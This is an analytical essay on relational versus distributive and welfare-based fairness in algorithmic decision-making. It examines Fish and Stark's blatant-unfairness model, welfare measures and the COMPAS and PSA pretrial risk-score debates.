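Fish and Stark present the example as a thought experiment, but workers do make this kind of mistake. Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, asked German employees what they would earn if they had to change employers, and compared the answers with what happened to coworkers who had left. Workers whose pay would change by 10% expected a change of only about 1%. Those in low-paying firms were too pessimistic, and at firms around the 24th percentile of pay, they underestimated their outside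 option by about 10 percentage points.

In a separate experiment, Jäger and colleagues told some workers what similar people earned. Those workers revised their beliefs and became more willing to look for another job. Correcting the mistake at the low-paying firms would raise the number of people who quit by an estimated 11%, though this estimate is based on what people said they intended to do. These errors are much smaller than the gap between 0.4 and 1.5 in the example, but they also keep people in badly paid jobs they could leave.

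### Blatant unfairness

Fish and Stark define blatant unfairness for any game between two players who know the rules and each other's payoffs. An equilibrium is blatantly unfair to a player if

1. her payoff is zero or less, and
2. there is another equilibrium in which both players get more than zero.

The candidate who accepts 0.4 meets both conditions. Her payoff is $-0.6$, and an offer of 1.5, which would have given each side 0.5, could also have been a self-confirming equilibrium. Fish and Stark argue that she lacks social standing because the firm treats her as less worthwhile than an equally good candidate it thinks has other options. They acknowledge that no "hard evidence" can prove that such a relationship is unfair.

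They designed each feature of the definition to meet one of Anderson's concerns.

| Feature of the definition | Concern it answers |
|---|---|
| Her payoff must be above a fixed level, not just equal to other people's | Theories of equality can neglect workers with poor alternatives |
| The game has at least two players | Equality concerns relationships, not only results |
| The definition covers the whole equilibrium, not just the software | Decision-makers can exempt whomever they like from a fair system |
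| She doesn't have to prove that she is qualified | Institutions should not judge who is deserving |

The fixed level and the absence of any test of merit fit Anderson's theory well. Looking at the whole equilibrium is less of a safeguard, because the modeller has to decide what the game includes. A model limited to the software and the people who apply through it would leave out the directors' friends, just as an audit of the software would.

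Fish and Stark also appeal to Anderson's view that equals justify their conduct by principles acceptable to each other. They argue that the candidate could never accept the firm leaving her below zero when both could have gained. But in the game only a payoff can be acceptable or unacceptable, while Anderson is concerned with principles that people who see each other as equals could share. An employer might, for example, pay an acceptable wage to someone he despises without ever explaining anything to her.

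### How an unfair firm can satisfy the metrics

To show that fairness metrics do not prevent blatant unfairness, Fish and Stark first write the group metrics as a single formula. In the notation used earlier, where $A$ is the sensitive feature, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat Y$ the decision, they require

$$F_1(\hat Y,Y)\perp A\mid F_2(\hat Y,Y)$$

In words, once you know $F_2$, learning which group a person belongs to gives you no more information about $F_1$. For statistical parity, $F_1$ is the decision and $F_2$ is a constant. For equalized odds, $F_1$ is the decision and $F_2$ is the outcome. For calibration, or sufficiency, $F_1$ is the outcome and $F_2$ is the decision.

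Their main result, Proposition 3.4, is that in any two-player game of this kind with a blatantly unfair equilibrium, the firm has a strategy that satisfies the fairness metric and is blatantly unfair to at least one candidate. They prove this for a wide range of group metrics and for individual fairness. They also prove it for counterfactual fairness if the sensitive feature affects nothing else in the causal model.

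In most of the proof, the firm makes everyone the same bad offer, which passes the tests for the same reasons as the delivery firm's $6 wage. For accuracy parity, the firm makes one candidate the unfair offer and chooses the others so that each produces the same error.

Calibration again requires paying good workers a different wage from the rest. In the general proof, Fish and Stark assign each possible outcome its own wage, so the wage shows exactly how good a worker is and her group adds no further information.

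That construction requires a firm that knows in advance how every worker will turn out, but a firm with imperfect predictions could do much the same. It could take any score that satisfies sufficiency and pay a different wage, between 0 and 1, for each score. Each wage would then go to exactly the people who share a score, so the condition would still hold, and nobody would earn enough to live on.

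In the example in Corollary 3.5, every candidate would produce the same surplus, the firm offers each of them 0, and they accept because they believe they have no other options. These offers satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds, sufficiency and individual fairness. The metrics don't conflict here because the groups have the same base rates.

Fish and Stark call this an incompatibility result and compare it with the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues. It is a weaker result and, as they acknowledge, an easy one to prove. The earlier theorems show that a lender usually cannot satisfy certain metrics together, whereas this one shows only that satisfying a metric does not guarantee decent treatment. If the firm in the corollary offered everyone 1.5, it would pass all the same tests without being blatantly unfair to anyone. An employer can therefore keep the metrics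 and add a further requirement.

### Prejudice, statistics and false beliefs

Economists usually distinguish two sources of discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes the members of a group and avoids them even at some cost to himself. In statistical discrimination, an employer can't tell how productive each applicant is, so he relies on the average for the applicant's group. Statistical discrimination can be self-fulfilling. If employers rarely hire people from one group, its members have less reason to train, and their average productivity falls.

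Fish and Stark argue that their example is neither taste-based nor statistical discrimination. They rule out the first when the sensitive feature has no causal effect on the offer, and the second when every group produces the same average surplus. A firm that offers 0 to equally productive people meets both conditions. The firm also passes the Becker test, named after the economist Gary Becker, which compares the least productive worker hired from each group.

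However, it is doubtful that this firm is discriminating at all, because it offers everybody nothing and so treats them all alike. Economists usually define discrimination as "differential treatment of otherwise identical individuals" from different social groups (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019, *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*).

If the firm instead offers men 1.5 and equally productive women 0.4 because it thinks women have fewer options, it is discriminating. But gender now affects the offer, so Fish and Stark's condition no longer rules out prejudice. Statistical parity and equalized odds would also reveal the gap. Their argument works best for a category that nobody checks, such as former carers at a firm that compares only racial groups.

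Fish and Stark were also not the first to trace discrimination to false beliefs. Bohren and colleagues use the term "inaccurate statistical discrimination" for cases where employers treat groups differently because they are wrong about how productive each group is. They reviewed economics articles from 1990 to 2018 and found that about 62% distinguished prejudice from statistical motives, but fewer than 7% accounted for false beliefs in their analysis.

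Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some participants answered a set of questions and others, acting as employers, offered them wages. The employers offered Americans lower wages than Indians, although the two groups did equally well. A researcher who assumed that the employers knew this would have blamed prejudice. But when asked what they believed, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse. After seeing the true average scores, they adjusted their offers to match them more closely. Outside the laboratory, false beliefs can survive for years, because an employer who never hires from a group gets little evidence about it.

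The firm Fish and Stark describe makes a different mistake. It knows exactly how productive the candidate is but wrongly thinks she has nowhere else to go. Telling employers about group productivity would therefore not help her, but telling her what other firms pay might. Fish and Stark apply a known kind of explanation to people's bargaining position, which is a narrower contribution than discovering a new kind of discrimination.

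### Many applicants and few jobs

With more than two players, helping one person may hurt another, so Fish and Stark extend their definition. An equilibrium is blatantly unfair to someone who gets zero or less if there is another equilibrium in which she gets more than zero and anyone who does worse than before still gets more than zero.

If a firm can hire everyone who applies, this changes little, because each candidate is in effect playing her own two-player game. But suppose a firm is the only employer in town and has 10 jobs for 30 applicants. It offers each applicant either 1.5 or nothing. The 10 it hires get 0.5 each and the other 20 get $-1$, but this is not blatantly unfair to any of them, because the firm can give a job to one of the 20 only by taking it from one of the 10, who would then have nothing.

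This remains true if the firm gives all 10 jobs to men. Even if half the applicants are women who are just as qualified and just as poor, nothing is blatantly unfair under the definition, although the hiring violates statistical parity. Fish and Stark accept that a monopoly with few jobs is the "natural" setting for group metrics, but they think it might be better to change the setting, presumably so that people have other places to work. If there are as many employers as applicants, everyone could have a decent job, and low offers can be blatantly unfair again.

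The monopoly example shows that the definition can do only so much about racism and sexism. Fish and Stark argue that preventing blatant unfairness is necessary for preventing racial discrimination in hiring, but may not be sufficient. It clearly isn't sufficient where jobs are scarce, as they often are. Proposition 3.4 also does not extend to games with many players, because such a game may have no equilibrium that satisfies the group metrics.

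### Testing the definition

In the hiring game, any wage can be a self-confirming equilibrium, so there is always an alternative in which both sides gain. An outcome is therefore blatantly unfair to the candidate whenever her payoff is zero or less, so whether it counts as unfair depends entirely on where the zero point of her payoff is set.

The position of zero matters in Fish and Stark's model, whereas in ordinary game theory, adding 1 to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change what she will do. If the modeller measured the candidate's payoff by her wage alone, without subtracting what she needs, an offer of 0.4 would give her a positive payoff of 0.4 and nobody could object. Fish and Stark avoid this by setting zero at the agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. The mathematics therefore doesn't settle the central moral question of what counts as an acceptable wage.

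Whether a case is blatantly unfair also depends on the type of equilibrium. Suppose both sides face the same outside wage and know it. In every Nash equilibrium, the candidate then gets exactly what she could get elsewhere, because she can refuse a lower offer, the firm can do as well as it would by hiring a replacement, and the payoffs add up to 1 either way. If the outside wage is 1.5, she gets 0.5 and the bad outcome is impossible. If it is 0.4, she gets $-0.6$, but the better alternative is impossible. With Nash equilibrium in place of self-confirming equilibrium, neither case is blatantly unfair.

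Fish and Stark acknowledge that their choice of self-confirming equilibrium carries "significant normative weight". They chose it because they think a person's low standing consists partly in other people's attitudes, which keep that person from renegotiating the relationship. This is a good reason to include beliefs in the model, but it doesn't justify treating every outcome that some set of beliefs could support as a real alternative.

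The difficulty is clearest when the beliefs are true. Suppose the market pays 0.4 and everyone knows it. The candidate gets $-0.6$, which is blatantly unfair because there is a self-confirming equilibrium in which she earns 1.5. But the firm would pay her 1.5 only if it wrongly believed that she could earn that elsewhere and that a replacement would cost as much. Fish and Stark reply that calling the present situation unfair does not make the alternative fair, and that the remedy may be to change the market.

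Anderson would probably agree about the remedy, since she thinks society must ensure that full-time work pays enough to live on. But then the fault lies in the labour market, not in the relationship between this firm and this candidate. Fish and Stark argued that the pressure on the candidate comes from the relationship rather than from outside, because a better equilibrium exists. In this case a better equilibrium exists, but the pressure still comes from outside.

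The definition also doesn't depend on what the firm knows. Suppose the firm knows that the market pays 1.5 and that the candidate thinks she can get only 0.4. It offers 0.4 and she accepts. This is still a self-confirming equilibrium, because her mistake is enough to sustain it. The payoffs are the same as when the firm shared her mistake, so the definition classifies the case the same way. But now the firm is taking advantage of her, and it couldn't honestly explain its offer without losing her. That difference should matter in a theory based on what people can justify to one another.

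Finally, the definition applies to both sides, so if the firm pays 2.2 and loses 0.2, the outcome is blatantly unfair to the firm. Fish and Stark note this possibility but set it aside, partly because a firm may not count as a moral agent. The problem largely remains when the employer is a single person, because a shopkeeper who overpays his assistant has made a bad bargain but is not ranked as an inferior.

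### Unequal pay without false beliefs

A later model removes the mistaken beliefs. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, by Serafina Kamp and Benjamin Fish, describes a market in which firms and candidates are equally able and a coin toss decides who makes the first offer. The two sides take turns proposing how to split the surplus, which shrinks with each round. Either side can leave to look for another match, but at a cost.

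Kamp and Fish use subgame perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it allows only threats that people would actually carry out. They prove that many splits can still persist, including very unequal ones. For example, suppose two types of candidate are equally common, the surplus shrinks by a tenth in each round, and anyone who leaves keeps only a fifth of the value of a new match. Their formulas then give an equilibrium in which one type gets 84% of the surplus and the other gets 6%, although both do the job equally well.

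Each side accepts such a split because it correctly expects that holding out would not get it more. A shared understanding of how much each type will settle for sustains the inequality, and this understanding resembles a social norm. Kamp and Fish mention norms that discourage women from negotiating over pay. They warn that equalizing pay once might not last if everyone kept bargaining the same way.

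Software could also learn such habits. In a simpler version of the game, Kamp and Fish let two learning programs bargain with each other repeatedly. Each program picks the strategy that would have done best so far, with a penalty for straying from a reference point. In the one-round game, they settle on the smallest of three starting values: the proposer's first offer, the least the responder would first accept, and the responder's reference point. In a two-round example, a firm begins by offering half of the surplus to two equally good candidates. With wages in steps of 5%, one candidate can end up with 5% and the other with 95%, only because their programs started from different strategies.

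This is better evidence than the original game that inequality can come from how people deal with one another, since nobody is mistaken, less able or poorer to begin with. But Kamp and Fish still detect the inequality by comparing pay, and they acknowledge that a fairness metric could detect it too if the two types were men and women. They model a relational cause of unequal shares, while Anderson also objects to unequal relationships between people whose shares are equal.

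### Power over a well-paid worker

Suppose a worker earns 1.5 and so shares the surplus equally with her employer. He can dismiss her without giving a reason, change her hours overnight and punish her for what she posts online. She keeps her opinions to herself and tries to please him. Her payoff is 0.5, so the arrangement is not blatantly unfair, but it is a clear case of what Anderson calls domination.

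The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, which *Digital Domination* (2025) applies to AI, explains what is missing. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that she is in a position to make. This definition doesn't depend on her pay, and he can dominate her without ever interfering. For example, a kind employer who leaves his employee alone still dominates her if her freedom from interference depends on his staying kind.

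A modeller could try to include this in the game by subtracting something from her payoff. If the modeller subtracts only the harm the employer actually does, her payoff doesn't change under a kind employer, and the problem remains. If the modeller subtracts a fixed amount for being in his power, the result is correct, but only because someone has already judged that she is dominated and entered that judgment as a number. Fish and Stark recognize part of the difficulty. They write that the most important actions are those that change the game itself, but they leave control over its rules to future work.

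A more promising approach is to measure what people can do to one another separately from what they receive. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) does this for mechanisms, rules that turn people's choices into outcomes. It defines a person's freedom as the range of outcomes she can choose for herself, and her power over others as the range of outcomes she can choose for them. By this measure, the employer who sets the rota has a great deal of power over the worker, and raising the worker's pay would not reduce it.

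This is closer to Anderson's concern than a minimum payoff is, but it does not measure whether people have to answer for how they use their power. A judge may be able to choose among as many outcomes for a defendant as the employer can for his worker, even though the judge must give reasons and the decisions can be appealed.

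## How does relational fairness differ from raising people's welfare?

Welfare-based fairness means judging a decision rule by the well-being it produces. People who favour it share Fish and Stark's complaint that comparing groups can hide how badly everyone is doing. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalized groups, and can leave every group worse off. If the problem is low welfare, raising welfare might be enough, and it isn't obvious that we also need a theory of equal relationships.

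### Choosing a model without knowing who you will be

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) is an early proposal of this kind. It adapts Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. A developer imagines being one of the people her system will judge, without knowing which one, and picks the model she would prefer.

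Suppose four models predict salaries for the same five people, and each person's benefit depends on the prediction. The last column, explained below, is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Benefits to the five people | Total | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 each | 4 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 4 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 each | 5 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 5 | 0.996 |

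Someone who cares only about equality must prefer A to D. Yet four of the five people do clearly better under D, and the fifth loses only 0.02. To capture this, Heidari and colleagues convert each benefit $b_i$ into utility and take the average:

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

The table uses $\alpha=0.5$, the square root. Because the curve flattens as $b$ grows, an extra unit adds more to the score when it goes to someone who has little. So moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises $W$, as long as the two don't change places. When two models have the same total, the more equal one always scores higher, and a smaller $\alpha$ penalizes inequality more.

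The choice of $\alpha$ can change the ranking. If the aversion to inequality becomes extreme, only the worst-off person counts, and A beats D by 0.8 to 0.78. This limit is usually associated with Rawls, so the measure is closer to the approach of the economist John Harsanyi, in which people behind the veil maximize their expected utility.

Heidari and colleagues trained models to predict as accurately as possible while keeping $W$ above a chosen floor. They used the COMPAS data on defendants and the same data on crime in American communities as in their other paper. Raising the floor reduced accuracy, but it made benefits more equal between individuals and shrank the gaps in error rates between groups. On the crime data, however, the gap between the groups' average predictions first fell and then rose again. This happened because the model was meeting the floor mainly by adding the same amount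 to everybody's prediction, which raises welfare but leaves the groups as far apart as before.

Their "benefit" is also an odd measure of welfare. A defendant gets 0 if the model wrongly gives him the unfavourable label, 1 if it labels him correctly, and 1.5 if it gives him a favourable label he doesn't merit. A man correctly rated as likely to reoffend therefore scores the same as one correctly cleared, although the first may go to jail. The score measures welfare relative to what a person is supposed to deserve. This lends some support to Fish and Stark's charge that welfare-based methods still let an institution judge desert, but only against this version, because the formula would work equally well with days of freedom or hourly pay as the benefit.

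Economists have since widened the choice of objectives. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of methods for learning policies from data, describes a 2025 method by Fan, Qi and Xu that maximizes the average welfare of the worst-off fraction of the population. The fraction might be a tenth or a half, which allows objectives between maximizing everyone's average welfare and maximizing only the welfare of the worst-off person. The survey also describes work by Terschuur that can take account of inequality of opportunity and mobility between generations, so a welfare-based approach need not ignore either.

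### What Fish and Stark concede

Fish and Stark accept that a welfare rule would solve the problem in their hiring game. Maximizing the smaller of the two payoffs requires the firm and the candidate to split the surplus equally, and the result is not blatantly unfair. They describe their approach as "largely consistent" with welfare-based ones, though they have a different motive and consider only payoffs that can occur in equilibrium.

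They expect the approaches to differ in more complicated settings, where people don't agree on each other's payoffs, can talk to each other, and may have competing goals or not know what their goals should be. They don't model such a setting and leave the question open.

Relational fairness and welfare maximization can both favor consulting people when their needs are uncertain, so uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish the two approaches. Suppose a firm could offer a courier either $14 an hour with fixed shifts or $12 with the right to refuse a shift. Her father is getting ill, and she doesn't yet know how much the free time will matter to her. A relational egalitarian would want the firm to consult her. A firm that wanted to maximize her welfare would also consult her, since she knows more about her life than it does. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to generative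 AI tools, studying when a tool should ask its user a question and how the answer changes as the designer's welfare function becomes more averse to inequality.

Fish and Stark are right that relational fairness differs from raising people's welfare, but the difference doesn't depend on incomplete information. If the firm could predict the courier's answer perfectly from her past behaviour, asking her would add nothing to her welfare, except perhaps the pleasure of being asked. On Anderson's view the firm should still consult her, because equals take it for granted that they will consult one another.

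Disagreement about what counts as a benefit helps Fish and Stark's case more. If the firm thinks flexibility is a perk and the courier thinks it is a basic condition of a decent job, nobody can apply a welfare function until someone chooses between these views. Anderson would ask whether that choice can be justified to both. Her question identifies who is owed a justification but not which view is right, and Fish and Stark would need to add much more to turn it into a method.

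### Who chooses the objective?

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, distinguish "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity, from the outcome the affected person cares about, such as her income. Most fairness metrics allow unequal treatment when merit differs. An employer who could predict productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit would satisfy them automatically.

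Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, gives an example that recalls Anderson's carers. A company's software passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will look after elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system isn't biased because it maximizes profits as intended. Kasy concludes that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the firm's owners, though he exempts statistical parity, which makes no reference to merit. His conclusion is too strong when employers can't predict perfectly, because they may then maximize expected profit and still violate equalized odds.

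Kasy and Abebe propose measuring what a system does to inequality in the whole population. Imagine four equally large sets of people, the productive and unproductive members of a privileged group and of a disadvantaged one. The privileged start with an income of 1, the others with nothing, and a job adds 1. A subsidy leads the employer to hire everyone from the disadvantaged group, along with the productive members of the privileged group. Everybody then has 1, except the productive privileged, who have 2. This violates predictive parity, since only half of the disadvantaged hires are productive. If the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people and predictive parity holds, but the unproductive members of the disadvantaged group now have nothing. The variance of incomes rises from 3/16 to 1/2. (The example leaves out whoever was paying for the subsidy.)

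They found the same tension in the COMPAS data when they compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. The first lowers Black defendants' scores by one point and raises white defendants' scores by one point. The second gives the top score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the lowest score to everyone else. "Flagged" defendants are those who score above 4 out of 10, and the last column shows the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of jail time.

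| Scores | Flagged who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Spread in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves with each row. Kasy and Abebe report that inequality both between and within racial groups also grows at each step. But in their figures, the racial gap nearly doubles between the first row and the second, from about 12 days to 23.5, and then stays almost the same, while most of the growth in overall spread comes with perfect prediction. The jail times are estimates that rest on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded features.

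Their other proposal concerns power. Given a set of decisions, one can work out how much weight the decision-maker would have to give each person's welfare for those decisions to be optimal. Suppose a place in a clinic's programme costs $500, and the clinic refuses a woman who would gain $1,000 worth of benefit but admits a man who would gain $250 worth. To justify both decisions, the clinic must count a dollar of her benefit as worth less than 50 cents and a dollar of his as worth more than $2, so it is acting as if his interests mattered over four times as much as hers.

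This comes close to what Anderson calls standing, the question of whose interests count. It is less useful for analyzing domination. Kasy and Abebe ask who owns the data and who chooses the objective, but the weights depend only on the decisions and their effects. Two institutions that make the same decisions will get the same weights even if only one of them is accountable for those decisions.

### Two lenders

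Imagine two lenders that each give credit lines to the same 100 people on the same terms. The first can cancel a borrower's credit only for reasons it states to her, and she can appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. The second can cancel at any moment without explanation, though it has never done so.

Suppose the credit is worth 10 units of well-being to each borrower. If the second lender's customers haven't noticed the cancellation clause, they get 10, like the first lender's. If they have noticed it, they may worry. A café owner who needs her credit line to pay suppliers might keep quiet at a public meeting about the lender's plans for her street. Suppose this lowers each borrower's well-being by 1 unit, to 9. The second lender could make up for the loss with an annual rebate worth 2 units, which would bring each of its borrowers to 11.

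| Account | Nobody has noticed the clause | Borrowers worry | Borrowers worry but get a rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive (fairness metrics) | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Welfare-based | No difference (10 and 10) | First lender is better (10 and 9) | Second lender is better (10 and 11) |
| Relational | First lender is better | First lender is better | First lender is better |

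The metrics are the same for both lenders because the same people get the same credit, and a rebate for everyone doesn't change any gap between groups. The second lender's borrowers all equally lack security against arbitrary cancellation, so there would be no inequality among them even if a defender of distributive equality counted that security as another good to distribute. A relational egalitarian objects to the inequality between the borrowers and the lender.

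The bottom row assumes that the appeals are real. The first lender would have little advantage if its reasons were insulting or nobody ever won an appeal. The row also compares only how people stand in relation to one another. A relational egalitarian might still advise the café owner to take the rebate if she badly needs the money, while regretting that she has to choose.

Some current research uses welfare measures to assess who should distribute resources. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models by how well they allocate welfare, multiplying a fairness score by an efficiency score. DeepSeek-V3-0324 came first, although it ranked 25th on Arena, which measures general conversational ability. Such a ranking could help a government choose a model to hand out benefits, but it would not settle whether people should have to accept the model's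 decisions without a way to challenge them, as the second lender's customers do.

### Does equality matter apart from well-being?

A welfarist has a good reply to the first column of the lenders' table. He can say that being at someone's mercy is bad for a person even if she never notices, so the second lender's borrowers should score below 10. Arneson can argue this way because he defines well-being as achieving what is objectively worthwhile in life, not as feeling content or getting what one wants. He counts wide freedom as part of a good life. He also accepts that Anderson's democratic equality may be a reasonably good means to his own ends in modern conditions.

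He still thinks that relationships matter only through their effect on well-being, and that a relationship is oppressive only if its effects are. For his best argument, he imagines a society whose members relate as perfect equals but live "avoidably miserable and blighted lives". If some inequality in their relationships would make those lives much better, he thinks they should introduce it, and it is hard to insist that they stay equal and miserable instead. He says the same of invasions of privacy, paternalism and limits on equal political participation, provided that they really improve people's lives and spread the improvement fairly.

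Anderson allows some compromises, but she denies that the value of equality lies in welfare. In her December 1999 reply, she discusses *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down racial segregation in public schools. The Court cited research suggesting that segregation made Black children feel inferior and so hampered their learning. Anderson thinks segregation would have been wrong even if the children had been strong enough to bear it without psychological harm, because it branded them as inferiors.

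Christiano mentions Anderson's opposition to welfarism but sets it aside. Anderson thought Arneson disagreed with her more fundamentally than her other two critics in the symposium did.

The *Brown* example refutes the view that segregation is wrong only because of how it makes children feel or perform. It is less decisive against Arneson, who can say that being branded an inferior makes a life go worse in itself. A harder case for him would be a segregated system with such good teachers that the Black children's lives went better overall, even counting the insult. If no integrated system could do as well, Arneson would have to approve of the segregated one. Anderson would not, and her view is more convincing here, because someone who has been more than compensated for an insult has still been insulted. Other considerations might still outweigh equal standing, but they would not cancel the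 wrong.

Arneson maintains his position in a later essay, *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable*, which compares relational and welfarist egalitarianism and suggests that the welfarist kind is more morally attractive.

Anderson also anticipated an objection about consequences. Suppose a flu virus gave Black children a cold but killed white children. She would allow schools to separate them until the epidemic passed, and denies that this would compromise racial equality at all. On her account, the principle of racial equality limits the reasons on which a state may act, rather than requiring any particular state of affairs. Above all, it rules out acting from contempt or hostility, and schools that separated children to save lives would be acting from neither.

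That answer works for the epidemic, but it may not work for the two lenders. The second lender may have no contempt for anyone and may have written the clause because appeals are expensive, or copied it from a standard contract. In that case, a rule against contemptuous reasons would not prohibit the clause. To criticize this lender, Anderson has to rely on her account of domination, which applies even if the lender's motives are innocent.

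## What would relational equality change in pretrial risk scores?

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused person can go home or must wait in jail for trial. Many American judges see a computed risk score before they decide. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022), Marilyn Zhang uses Anderson's theory to argue that courts should lower the scores of Black defendants. Her proposal is more specific than Fish and Stark's definition, and much of it depends on the effects of detention, which researchers have studied closely.

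### How courts use the scores

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the most common tools. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record, as Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a warning flag for violence. Each county converts the scores into a recommendation about bail and supervision, which judges may ignore. An undated count, *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, found 11 whole states and 178 other counties using the PSA or another common national tool. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) report in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had adopted the PSA by December 2025.

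Most of these tools are simple formulas rather than AI that learns complex patterns, and they predict moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC, a standard measure of predictive power, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that a defendant who goes on to reoffend gets a higher score than one who doesn't 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

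### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the score in Chouldechova's example, uses a questionnaire that people answer when they arrive at the jail. Its scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, argued that COMPAS was biased against Black people. The figures below come from counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica followed defendants for two years and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of rearrest.

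| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored above low | 59% | 35% |
| Scored above low, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored above low | 63% | 59% |
| Predictions that were correct | 64% | 67% |

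Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score classified Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to defendants, especially those wrongly labeled as future criminals. Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova proved that when a given score corresponds to roughly the same chance of rearrest for each race, error rates will usually be unequal if one group has a higher rearrest rate.

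Later work has corrected the data but has not settled the dispute. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its sample. The overall rearrest rate should have been 36%, not 45%, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly changed. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examined how soon people reoffended. Within each risk group, it found no racial gap at first, but one appeared after about nine months among people with low scores, perhaps because of differences in housing, work and social support. This supports Northpointe on a narrow point, since a judge deciding on pretrial release cares mostly about the first few months.

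### Why equal accuracy isn't enough

Zhang begins with six prominent metrics and argues that all but statistical parity equalize some form of accuracy. She uses "accuracy" loosely to include error rates and the reliability of a score, as well as the share of correct predictions. A tool can be equal in one of these respects and very unequal in another, as COMPAS is.

She also misdescribes the false positive rate as the share of detained defendants who would not have committed a crime. The standard definition is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool marks as high-risk. By her definition, COMPAS would treat white defendants slightly worse, because 41% of the white people it flagged did not reoffend, compared with 37% of the Black people. But her figures come from ProPublica, which used the standard definition, so correcting her wording does not undermine her argument.

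She then argues that nobody can measure accuracy properly, because courts know only whom the police arrested, not who committed a crime. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, a Black defendant from one of them will have more arrests than a defendant from elsewhere who behaved identically. A tool trained on those records will rate the Black defendant as riskier, and later arrests will seem to confirm the rating.

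In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) trained their own model on the COMPAS data and adjusted it towards statistical parity. Its accuracy in predicting rearrest fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for everyone else. They argue that this drop is not a real loss to society, because rearrest exaggerates racial differences in crime. They are right that we can't use a biased measure to determine how much worse the adjusted model predicts crime, but for the same reason we can't use it to conclude that the model predicts crime equally well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest relying more on outcomes such as missed court dates, which depend less on where the police patrol.

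Zhang thinks equal accuracy would not be enough, even if courts could measure it perfectly, because of two kinds of injustice.

Errors can concentrate injustice by falling mainly on one group. COMPAS makes mistakes about as often with Black defendants as with white ones, but its mistakes with Black defendants more often involve rating a harmless person as dangerous, which is the worse mistake for the defendant. Concentrated risk can also harm people before any error occurs. If a surveillance system is more likely to mistake Black people for criminals, they may avoid the places it monitors.

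Equalizing the error rates would solve this problem, but errors could still *compound* injustice by doing more damage to people who are already badly treated. Suppose the false positive rate is 20% for both races. If many people in a Black neighbourhood are already in jail or prison, Zhang argues, each further detention puts more strain on families and networks that have few resources left. The same number of mistakes would do less harm in a white neighbourhood with few people in jail.

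### What detention does

To explain why this damage matters for equality, Zhang goes through the three roles in which Anderson guarantees basic capabilities.

As human beings, detainees face assault, overcrowding, disease and a higher risk of suicide. Their children suffer from the separation. People in neighbourhoods with high incarceration rates are more likely to have mental disorders, even if they have never been jailed.

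Detention harms people as participants in social cooperation. They lose jobs and homes, and many plead guilty to get out. *Pretrial Detention* (2024), a research summary from the reform group Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, reports that detention in Philadelphia raised the likelihood of conviction by 13% and lengthened incarceration sentences by 42%. In Philadelphia and Miami, defendants released before trial were about 25% more likely to have a formal job three to four years later. The Council on Criminal Justice (2023) found that detention in St. Louis roughly doubled the odds of a guilty plea. *Pretrial Detention and the Costs of System Overreach*, by Wakefield and Andersen, shows that Danish men held before trial had worse employment outcomes even if they were never convicted.

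As citizens, detainees keep the right to vote but often can't get a ballot. Detention also carries a stigma, even without a conviction. Zhang adds that jailing more Black people strengthens the public association of Blackness with crime, which then affects the job and housing searches of Black people who have never been arrested.

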